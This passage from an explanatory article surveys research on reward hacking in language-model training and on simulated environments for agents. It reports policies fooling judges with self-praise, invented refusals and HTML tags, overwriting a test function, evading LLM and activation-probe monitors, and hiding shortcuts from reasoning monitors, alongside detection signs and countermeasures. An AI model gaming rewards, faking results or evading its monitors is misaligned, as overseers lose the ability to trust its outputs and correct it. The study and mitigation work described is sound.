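$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

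If $X$ and $Z$ vary equally, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward, so true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. The gold score did fall, so either the noise had a distribution for which this doesn't hold or the proxies made systematic errors.

Training a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted the win rates of such policies, as judged by GPT-4.

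### Planting a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score of a judge that applies a rubric as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking then means that training raises the average of $B$ while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. In an ordinary run nobody can observe this, because the judge returns only the total.

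The researchers therefore planted a bias in the reward. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second checked whether the answer had a chosen feature. Answers with the feature received an extra 0.5 reward. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, a fixed format and explicit self-praise. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on either general instructions or health questions.

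Hacking developed in six of the eight runs. It did not develop with blessings on general instructions or with the fixed format on health questions, possibly because the policy rarely produced those features on those prompts. That would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that training can't reinforce a pattern that almost never appears.

| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
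|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds that a good answer has the feature by the odds that a bad answer has it. Features that often accompany good answers tended to spread early, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, so it took much longer to spread. This pattern comes from only six runs and is worth testing further.

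After hacking began, most features spread quickly, but the fixed format did not. When the researchers asked the untrained policy to use each feature, it used the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast the format spread.

Training with the self-praise bonus could leave a policy worse than it was before training. On the health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus. But a developer who relied on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that another language model judges, would have preferred the hacked policy. In the instruction runs, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without the bonus.

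A fixed bonus for one detectable feature is an easier target than the overlapping biases of a real judge. The unmodified judge in these runs presumably had biases too.

### A gold check with the same weakness

Many developers now use judges that reason in writing before they give a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether such judges are harder to exploit. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge and scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on these scores as training judges. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly, while the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

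Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge severely hacked it. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge's scores fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score but didn't prevent the hacking. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. Agreement with the gold judge before training didn't predict this difference. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 on a 100-point agreement scale, slightly below the largest non-reasoning judge's 87.8.

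Then Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the most successful policy, a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. It had stopped answering requests. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and cited an invented platform policy against writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, followed by an assessment that the refusal was correct. The gold judge gave this a 9. The policy used the same strategy in all 100 examples the researchers inspected.

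The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of answers, came within a point of OpenAI's o3 on the benchmark's hard prompts by inventing extra requirements and then meeting them. The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target the fake refusals, but the judge still accepted them.

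The imitation stage seems to explain why the gold scores rose. Reasoning judges trained without it agreed with the gold judge almost as well at the 4-billion-parameter size (85.1), but the gold scores of policies trained against them still rose and then fell, as usual. The judges trained with imitation had probably learned the gold judge's errors along with its standards, so the same exploits worked on both. The model used for the gold check should therefore play no part in training the judge, and people should read some of the outputs even when every score is rising.

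### Signs to watch during a run

These experiments suggest several things to track:

- The judge's score rises while the gold check stalls or falls. This is the most direct sign, provided that the gold check doesn't share the judge's weakness.
- One phrase, symbol or layout spreads through the highest-scoring outputs. A comparison of top-scoring outputs from early and late in the run can reveal this even if each output looks reasonable by itself.
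- Outputs increasingly praise themselves, declare that they meet the criteria, or add text addressed to the grader.
- Average length changes abruptly. Policies often write more to please a judge, but the one that fooled Zhao and colleagues' judge shrank its answers to a few words.
- The gradient norm rises. This is the overall size of the change to the policy's parameters that the reward calls for. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw it increase as a policy began to fool its judge.

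Correcting for length is not enough to prevent over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction did not reduce it and may have made it worse.

Some of this checking can be automated. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs without access to the unbiased scores. It compares early and late outputs, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is, and narrows down when it began. Over six hacked runs, the best version's estimates of when the shortcut began were off by an average of 20 steps, compared with 33 to 70 for general coding agents given the same logs. Monitors that read the log one step at a time missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

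### Penalties on distance and on sharp gains

A KL penalty makes it costly for the policy to move away from its starting behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish an exploit from a new skill. Suppose a pattern earns $g$ more reward than everything else the policy might write. The policy that maximises reward minus $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$ multiplies the starting odds of that pattern by

$$e^{g/\beta}.$$

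(Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, not the $\beta$ in Gao and colleagues' curve.) If a pattern starts in one output in a thousand and earns an extra 0.5 reward, the best policy under the penalty uses it in 99.6% of outputs when $\beta = 0.04$ and in 13% when $\beta = 0.1$. But the penalty holds back an equally rare and equally rewarded improvement just as much.

Experiments with penalties have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and hacking occurred at every weight. Ackermann and colleagues had more success on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Their judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saw the problem, the true answer and the policy's full response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.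 The table gives the true accuracy of two Qwen2.5 policies after training with this judge or with a rule that checked the answer.

| Training | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

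The KL penalty prevented the larger policy from collapsing when the judge supplied the reward. With the rule-based reward, which left less to exploit, the penalty made the smaller policy about eight points worse.

Gradient regularisation, the method that did best in all four columns, penalises the size of the gradient instead of the distance travelled:

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R\big] - \gamma \,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

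Here $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters and $J$ for its expected proxy reward. The idea is that many exploits sit on narrow peaks of the judge's score. Adding an HTML tag to a wrong answer hardly changes its meaning but may change its score from 1 to 5. If true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, a jump like this must be a judging error. Ackermann and colleagues proved a version of the argument. Call two answers a sharp pair if they are within a distance $\delta$ of each other but their proxy scores differ by more than $K$. If the true reward can change by at most $L\delta$ over that distance, with $K > L\delta$, then

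$$\text{excess error of the proxy} \;\geq\; 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 \, P(\text{sharp pair}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the error is the Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's current outputs. A small gradient pushes training towards flat regions, where sharp pairs are less likely.

The algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to estimate the penalty's effect. It can reuse the same outputs for both calculations. In one experiment, this procedure lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds.

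The proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, and language models have neither. It also doesn't cover exploits in flat regions, and in such regions a low gradient norm could be falsely reassuring. The fake refusals in Liu and colleagues' study may be exploits of this kind, since the judge accepted them on many prompts and in many wordings. The published tests used policies of at most 3 billion parameters. Even with regularisation, training with the judge produced less accurate policies than training with the rule.

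### Reference answers and rule checks

Giving the judge a correct answer should prevent many ordinary mistakes, because the judge can compare answers instead of making an open-ended assessment of quality. But the GSM8K judge had the true answer and still accepted brackets and tags, and the judges that Zhao and colleagues fooled with a colon also had reference answers. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues gave their largest non-reasoning judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold judge, its agreement rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but policies still hacked it.

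A rule-based check removes the judge from part of the decision. This approach suits agents that operate websites and apps, because the environment often leaves evidence that code can inspect, such as a new browser address or a confirmed database transaction. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trend towards combining several types of reward for such agents.

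How the two rewards combine makes a large difference. Suppose the rule supplies a share $\lambda$ of the reward and the judge supplies the rest. In the arithmetic example from the previous section, the policy solved 16.6% of its problems, honest attempts earned an average of 0.24 from the judge, and a worthless claim of correctness earned 0.90. The claim fails the rule check, so honest work earns more on average only if

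$$0.166\lambda + 0.24(1 - \lambda) > 0.90(1 - \lambda),$$

which requires $\lambda$ to be at least 0.80. If the policy solved 60% of its problems, honest attempts would earn an average of 0.61 from the judge instead of 0.24, and a $\lambda$ of about a third would be enough. A safer design counts the judge's score only when the rule check passes, so that the empty claim earns nothing at all. *OpenWebRL* uses a gate of this kind when it requires valid tool calls before it rewards a run.

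Policies can also exploit rule-based rewards. On GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues combined rewards for correctness and format, and without regularisation the smaller policy focused too much on format. On harder mathematics problems, unregularised accuracy on the easiest fifth of question types kept rising between steps 250 and 1,000, from 87.0% to 87.9%, while accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%.

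### Monitors that flag hacking

A monitor is a second model that looks for cheating while the main reward scores the task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested monitors on a programming task with a known loophole. The policy, Qwen3-4B, earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but it could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, it learned to do this in every run on the standard problems.

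One type of monitor was a language model that read the code. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Both had looked accurate before training, but when either one triggered a penalty, most runs still ended in hacking.

The payoffs show how accurate a monitor has to be. A successful hack earns 3.5 points. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, the expected reward for hacking is

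$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8.$$

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and triggers a false alarm 10% of the time, so its expected reward is

$$0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

Honest work gets more reward than hacking as long as the monitor catches more than 75% of hacks. A real monitor may start above that level and then drop below it as the policy learns what the monitor misses. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors worked at least as well as the real ones because they had no consistent weakness for the policy to exploit.

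Policies trained against the language-model monitor learned to make their hacks look legitimate. The share of hacked programs with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Policies trained against the probe first found hacks that it already missed, then changed their internal activations so that it missed more. A penalty on the output was enough to cause this, although the policy never had direct access to the probe.

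Wong and colleagues varied how the monitor affected training. Weak or rare penalties did not stop hacking. Stronger penalties suppressed it better but also strengthened the incentive to evade the monitor. When the monitor was a probe and the penalty was strongest, 40% of runs degenerated into producing almost entirely incorrect code. Removing flagged outputs from training, without penalising them, stopped policies from changing their activations to evade the probe, but the policies could still use hacks that the probe had never detected.

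Easier problems also helped, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on an easy set led to hacking, compared with all runs on the hard set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easy set.

The researchers applied these lessons to two other tasks, using a stronger monitor, a lower flagging threshold and easier problems. In medical chat, where the loophole was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the hacking rate was 23 percentage points lower than without a monitor. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the original language-model monitor had no effect on fabricated facts, while the improved one cut the hacking rate by 86 percentage points. A probe did much worse on biographies, catching 68% of cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the run.

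These are known loopholes in tasks with labels for hacking, and a 4-billion-parameter policy may evade monitors less skilfully than a larger one would.

### Retraining, strengthening and adding judges

If the policy's outputs have moved away from the outputs the judge was trained to score, a developer can label some of the new ones and retrain the judge on them. Ackermann and colleagues note that researchers updated reward models this way as early as 2017, but each round of labelling takes time and money. Retraining also needs a labeller that can recognise the exploit. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, retraining on new labels from the gold judge would have led the training judge to give fake refusals a 9.

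Wong and colleagues trained a probe on outputs from three unmonitored runs in which the policy had learned to hack. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe, no hacking took hold and the policy's activations did not shift to evade the probe. In seven other runs with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as they had against a probe trained on unrelated data. A probe updated on outputs from one run may therefore not stay effective throughout the next.

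A stronger judge usually stays accurate for longer during training. Wong and colleagues compared four large models as monitors and found similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy as training went on. With GLM 5.1 as the monitor, the policy ended up solving 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3-235B. Asking the monitor to reason first helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse, apparently because reasoning made it more likely to accept a misleading comment in the code.

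Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If $n$ judges' errors have the same variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two, which matches the figure that Gupta and Joshi cite. Training can make the overlap worse. After policies learned to evade Qwen3-235B, its accuracy had dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three other monitors that had taken no part in training had dropped by 30% to 34%. An ensemble can be more cautious and use the lowest score that any of its members gives. This blocks an exploit if at least one judge rejects it, but it also gives a strict or mistaken judge a veto over good answers.

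### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can often find an admission of cheating there. Penalising such admissions can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well.

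*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who tracked only the terms in the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty worked. If the solution features are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

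In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts because of the penalty. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

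## Building a simulated environment from a language model

In most of the experiments so far, the language model only scored what an agent or chatbot did. A simulator instead produces the environment's response to each action. To build one, developers can prompt a strong general model to act as the environment, fine-tune a small model on recorded transitions, train a large model for the purpose, or have a model write the environment as a program.

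The choice between writing a simulator in code and using a language model depends largely on whether anyone can state the environment's rules exactly. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, recommends code when the rules can be stated, as with a game or a software tool. A program gives the same response every time, and people can check it. A language model suits environments that depend on broad knowledge, such as the open web. For these, the survey favours training the model if there are enough recorded transitions and prompting it if there are few.

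### Prompting a general model

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Simia, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate environments without further training. One of its settings is OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving calendars, emails and documents. At each step, o4-mini receives the task, the application currently open, a list of valid actions and their formats, the history and the agent's new action. Simia prompts it to reject any action that isn't on the list and otherwise to return a realistic result.

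In the customer-service setting, the agent looks up records and talks to a customer, and o4-mini supplies both the records and the customer's messages. Here the prompt includes a reference conversation. o4-mini should reuse any lookup result that appears in it and otherwise make up a reasonable one. In one published example, the agent requests an airline customer's profile, which nobody looked up in the reference conversation. o4-mini takes what it can from the reservation details and fills the other fields with plausible data.

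Such inventions could lead GRPO to reinforce attempts that succeed by luck. Simia compares 16 attempts at each task, and o4-mini runs at a temperature of 1.0, so its responses vary between attempts. If refunds depend on a customer's membership level, and o4-mini invents that level, it could make the customer eligible in some attempts and not in others.

The main advantage of prompting is that a new environment needs only a description of its tools and rules, plus an example or two. Li, Inan and colleagues present the method as working without the real environment's data, although their OfficeBench prompt includes a slot for each task's data. The main drawback is that every step requires a call to a large model. If each of the 16 attempts takes ten steps, simulating one task takes 160 calls and scoring it takes 16 more.

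A prompted simulator may also give more helpful feedback than the real software. OfficeBench returns a short, fixed message when an action fails. In one case study, o4-mini, acting as the simulator, instead returned an explanation that the agent's proposed time overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent adjusted its plan and earned the reward. Li, Inan and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it may well speed up learning. But an agent trained this way could depend on explanations it won't get from the real software.

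A prompted model can't simulate anything it lacks information about, and its errors build up over a run. Some developers therefore add outside knowledge to the prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues describe two such systems. R-WoM retrieves tutorials and stays useful for up to three steps ahead on desktop tasks. WorldMind turns failed predictions into rules, such as having to hold a knife before slicing.

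In Simia, the model can also write a whole run in one call, including the user's, the agent's and the environment's turns. Li, Inan and colleagues expanded about 5,000 customer-service conversations into 90,000 this way. An agent can imitate these conversations, but it can't try its own actions and see what happens.

### One simulated step in DreamGym

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, fine-tuned a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, for a system called DreamGym. DreamGym represents states as simplified text, such as a clean list of a shop page's products and buttons instead of its raw HTML. When an agent moves to the real environment, a conversion step puts real pages into the same format.

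Suppose the agent with the sneaker instruction searches for "waterproof sneakers". Besides the current page and this action, the simulator receives:

- the history of the run, so that new pages don't contradict earlier ones
- the task instruction
- a few similar transitions from a store of past experience, called the replay buffer

It then writes out its reasoning $z_t$, the next state $s_{t+1}$ and the reward $r_{t+1}$:

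$$(z_t, s_{t+1}, r_{t+1}) \sim M_\theta\big(h_t, \{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}, x\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to and including the latest action, the $d_j$ are the retrieved transitions and $x$ is the task. In this example, the reasoning might be that the query leaves out the colour, so the results should be waterproof sneakers mostly in other colours. The next state would list such sneakers, and the reward would be 0. The reward can be 1 only at the final step, and only if the agent has completed the task, so the hard-soled sneaker that gets 0.75 under WebShop's own formula would get 0 here.

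DreamGym finds similar transitions by picking the $k$ whose states and actions have the closest embeddings. The buffer starts with real transitions and gains simulated ones during training. Adding these keeps the examples relevant to what the agent currently does, but a mistake in a simulated transition could be reused as an example for later steps.

For the WebShop simulator, Chen and colleagues combined 1,600 human demonstrations with 2,000 runs collected by an expert agent and by random exploration. A stronger language model then wrote an explanation $z_t^*$ for every transition. The training loss is

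$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log P_\theta\big(z_t^* \mid s_t, a_t, h_t, d\big) - \log P_\theta\big(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z_t^*, h_t, d\big)\Big].$$

The second probability is conditional on the explanation, so the two terms add up to the negative log-probability of writing the explanation and then the state. The simulator therefore learns by ordinary imitation of the combined text. The loss has no separate term for the reward.

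The instructions for writing the explanations affect what the simulator learns. The stronger model's input includes whether the whole run succeeded. For each step, the model assesses whether the agent's action was likely to succeed, then explains how the environment should respond. For a page of search results, the explanation should include whether the target product ought to appear. A real search engine returns whatever its index matches, but in DreamGym an assessment of the agent's query helps determine the page, so the agent may partly learn which queries the simulator rates as good.

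### Choosing tasks by reward variance

The same model also writes new tasks, as variations on existing ones. To choose which tasks to vary, DreamGym looks at the $n$ rewards from the agent's attempts at each task and calculates

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

For rewards of 0 and 1, $V$ is highest when half the attempts succeed. With eight attempts, four successes give 0.25, one success gives 0.11, and eight failures or eight successes give 0. This measure suits GRPO, which gets no training signal from a task when all the attempts earn the same reward. A limit on the share of generated tasks in each round keeps the agent practising the original tasks too.

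Chen and colleagues take a reward variance above zero as a sign that a task is possible but hard, an inference that depends on accurate rewards. If the simulator wrongly marks an impossible task as solved in 30% of attempts, the expected variance is 0.21. A task that the agent really solves 10% of the time has a variance of only 0.09, so DreamGym would favor the impossible task when generating new variations.

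To see what each part contributes, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the trained agents' success in the actual benchmarks:

| Version | WebShop | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGym | 63.9% | 13.3% |
| Without the replay buffer | 59.2% | 9.7% |
| Without reasoning | 55.8% | 7.3% |
| Without new tasks | 57.3% | 7.3% |

Removing the reasoning hurt performance most on WebShop. The relative drop appears even larger on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, where the score fell from 13.3% to 7.3%, but that is a difference of ten tasks in a test of only 165.

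The 8-billion-parameter simulator, trained on only 10,000 recorded transitions, was good enough to train agents to more than 50% success on WebShop. Agents trained in a 3-billion-parameter version built from 20,000 transitions reached about 55%.

### A large simulator for seven kinds of environment

DreamGym needs a separate simulator for each environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a single model for seven kinds:

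- software tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP
- web search
- command-line terminals
- software engineering
- Android phones
- websites
- desktop operating systems

The last three use text descriptions of the screen instead of images. The team trained two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, on more than 10 million recorded trajectories. The trajectories came from the team's own virtual machines, public logs and earlier work on Qwen agents. Training had three stages.

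1. **Continued pre-training.** The model learned to predict environment responses and also read specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. A model that simulates a hospital's records system, for example, needs some medical knowledge. Many tool responses mostly repeat the request, so the team used only 5% of the tokens in the most repetitive responses to calculate the loss. The rest stayed in the context because later responses depend on them.

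2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learned to reason before each prediction. A general reasoning model made three attempts at each of 10,250 examples, and a judge picked the best. The team kept the 7,094 winners that scored above a threshold.

3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model predicted responses in 92,308 examples and received a score for each prediction. The team took only one step from each trajectory, because several steps from the same one shared a long opening and made training collapse.

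The model's prompt has five parts. A published example for the terminal includes the following.

| Part | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Task description | Predict exactly what a Linux terminal displays after each command |
| Action space | Keystrokes, shell commands and programs such as text editors |
| Initial state | Ubuntu 22.04, a list of installed packages, 41 GB of free disk space |
| Demonstrations | Commands that download a code repository, with their output |
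| Simulation instruction | Act as if only 2 GB is free; let a large package download fully, then fail to install for lack of space |

The initial state supplies facts that the agent hasn't seen but might discover. Without it, the simulator has to invent them, and the team found that poorly specified simulations gave agents little benefit. The simulation instruction can override the usual behaviour, as it does with the disk space here. A developer can use it to make a tool fail intermittently, split results over several pages or return only part of an answer. These conditions may be rare in a real environment, so an agent would otherwise get little practice with them.

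Instructions can also create fictional worlds for search agents. In one scenario, set in 2030, 430 people have moved to Mars, and the simulator produces matching news articles and population records. An agent can't answer questions about this world from memory, so it has to search. It's also less likely to mistake invented search results for facts about the real world.

### A simulator that praised itself

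In the third stage, the simulator is the policy being trained, so it can hack its reward like any other policy. A judge compares each predicted response with the real one and scores it from 1 to 5 on each of format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The average is multiplied by five to give a rubric score between 5 and 25. Some examples also have a program that checks the prediction and returns a rule score of 0 or 25. The team combined rubric and rule scores in a ratio of 9 to 1.

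*Qwen-AgentWorld* also describes two rewards that worked less well. In one, a judge decided whether the new prediction or one from the untrained policy was closer to the real response. Training was slow, partly because the judge's choice became unstable when both predictions were plausible. In the other, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from the real environment, which barely improved the simulator. A judge trying to pick the real response can only guess when the prediction is identical to it, so a perfect prediction may earn a random reward.

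With the rubric, the simulator learned to insert praise into its predictions. It stated that an operation had succeeded and that every field was correct, or repeated key terms from the judge's prompt. Other policies have learned self-praise too, but an agent that trains in the simulator treats these statements as feedback from the environment, and may learn to rely on confirmations that the real tool never gives.

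The team used three countermeasures:

- The rule checks give part of the reward for correctness that a judge's biases can't affect.
- The judge's prompt separates content that must match exactly, such as the text of a file, from content that only has to be plausible, such as a timestamp. Praise earns nothing where an exact match is required.
- A parser extracts the predicted response from the model's output. The judge never sees the model's reasoning, so praise there can't raise the score.

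The 9:1 mix is probably too weak to solve the problem alone. Suppose a prediction's reward is 0.9 times its rubric score plus 0.1 times its rule score. Praise that adds 4 points to the rubric score then adds 3.6 points to the reward. If the praise also makes a correct prediction fail its rule check, the loss is only 2.5 points. If the prediction was already wrong, or has no rule check, there is no loss. The other two measures deal with praise more directly.

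### Rewarding closeness to the real next state

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) avoids a judge altogether. Its method, RWML, uses an embedding model $e$ to compare the predicted next state $\hat s_{t+1}$ with the real one:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(e(\hat s_{t+1}), e(s_{t+1})\big) < \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\delta$ sets how close a prediction must be to the real state, though the wording can differ. Training needs only recorded transitions, not expert demonstrations or success labels. The trained model later becomes the agent, and the aim is for it to choose better actions because it has learned what they lead to. It doesn't replace the environment, unlike DreamGym or Qwen-AgentWorld's separate simulator.

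The researchers compared this reward with judgments from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, which saw both the predicted and the real state. The table shows the trained models' task success on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks.

| Reward for predictions | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Embedding distance | 32.6% | 38.8% |
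| Judge, yes or no | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| Judge, any score from 0 to 1 | 3.6% | 33.7% |

In one ALFWorld example, the agent was about to walk to a countertop, and the model predicted that the next observation would describe the countertop's contents or anything special about it. The judge gave this prediction full marks, although it would be true of almost any countertop and the judge's prompt required all the important information to be present. Like the mathematics judges in earlier experiments, this judge made the mistake despite having the real answer available. The graded version did much worse on ALFWorld, so the advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for finer ratings doesn't hold everywhere.

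The embedding reward also accepts some bad predictions. It accepted 76.2% of the model's predictions on ALFWorld after training, up from 16.8% before. Human raters, who checked whether predictions contained all the information needed to solve the task, accepted 67% of a smaller sample, up from 11%. The improvement is real, but a prediction can be close overall and still wrong about a detail the task depends on. In a published example, the task requires a knife. The trained model predicts a countertop with a knife, a spoon, a fork, a bowl and a bottle. The actual countertop has a spoon, two forks and some bottles, but its only knives are butter knives, which the game treats as a different object.

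Li, Wang and colleagues describe a reward called BehR that targets this kind of error. It takes a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the action $a_{t+1}$ that came next in the recorded run, and compares how likely that action is after each version of the state:

$$r = -\big|\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{t+1} \mid \hat s_{t+1})\big|$$

Suppose the next action is to click on the target product. If the reference policy gives that click a probability of 0.8 on the real page but 0.1 on a predicted page that leaves the product out, the reward is about −2.08. A predicted page with different wording but the right product would score close to 0. The reward depends on the reference policy, though. If an important detail doesn't affect the probability that policy gives to the next action, leaving it out won't lower the reward.

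Embeddings are also poor at checking structured data, because changing one value in a customer record may barely change its embedding. For tool responses in τ²-Bench, RWML therefore prompts the model for the structure of a record without its values. That may be enough to teach an agent what a tool does, but a simulator that replaced the tool would have to supply actual values, such as a reservation number.

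### Writing the environment as code

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that calling a language model at every step is slow. WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in 2024, instead has a model write Python functions for the environment's transitions and rewards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that this code then runs without further calls to the model.

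WorldCoder searches for a program that reproduces every transition the agent has recorded. If several programs fit, it prefers one in which a planner can find a route to a reward. The agent then tries the plan in the real environment. According to *CASSANDRA* (2026), which adapts the method, WorldCoder revises the program if the planner finds no successful plan or if a recorded transition contradicts it.

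For example, an early version of the code for a grid game might predict that a door opens whenever the agent walks into it. If the agent tries this and the door stays shut, the language model revises the code to fit the new transition, perhaps by requiring a key. Preferring programs that predict a reward encourages the agent to test its guesses, and a wrong guess produces evidence for the next revision. *Twin* (2026), which applies the idea to games with unknown controls and goals, separates the two requirements. Its program must match all recorded transitions before the agent may act, and optimism about rewards affects only planning and the search for goals.

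WorldCoder assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. *CASSANDRA* therefore used WorldCoder only for the predictable parts of a business simulation, which excluded profit because it was partly random. *One Life to Learn* (2025) handles randomness by weighting and combining many small programs to give a probability for every possible next state.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) warns that repeatedly writing and refining a program can also take a lot of computation. This computation matters less if many agents later train in the finished environment.

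Recent systems produce such environments in bulk. Li, Wang and colleagues describe several, each with its own way of checking the code:

- AWM has generated more than 1,000 environments, each backed by a database. Every tool call becomes a database query, and code can check the conditions before and after it.
- EnvScaler uses one agent to try unusual cases and another to inspect the resulting changes. It produced 191 verified environments.
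- AutoWebWorld models a website as a fixed set of states with definite moves between them.
- daVinci-Env built more than 45,000 software environments from over 10,000 code repositories.

None of these checks carries over easily to other kinds of environment, and Li, Wang and colleagues see no common standard for judging whether an environment is correct. A program can also make the same error every time, which makes the error easy for an agent to learn to exploit. The NetHack agents that used hallucination in the Oracle task exploited this kind of flaw in human-written code. However, a developer who finds such a flaw can correct the code directly.

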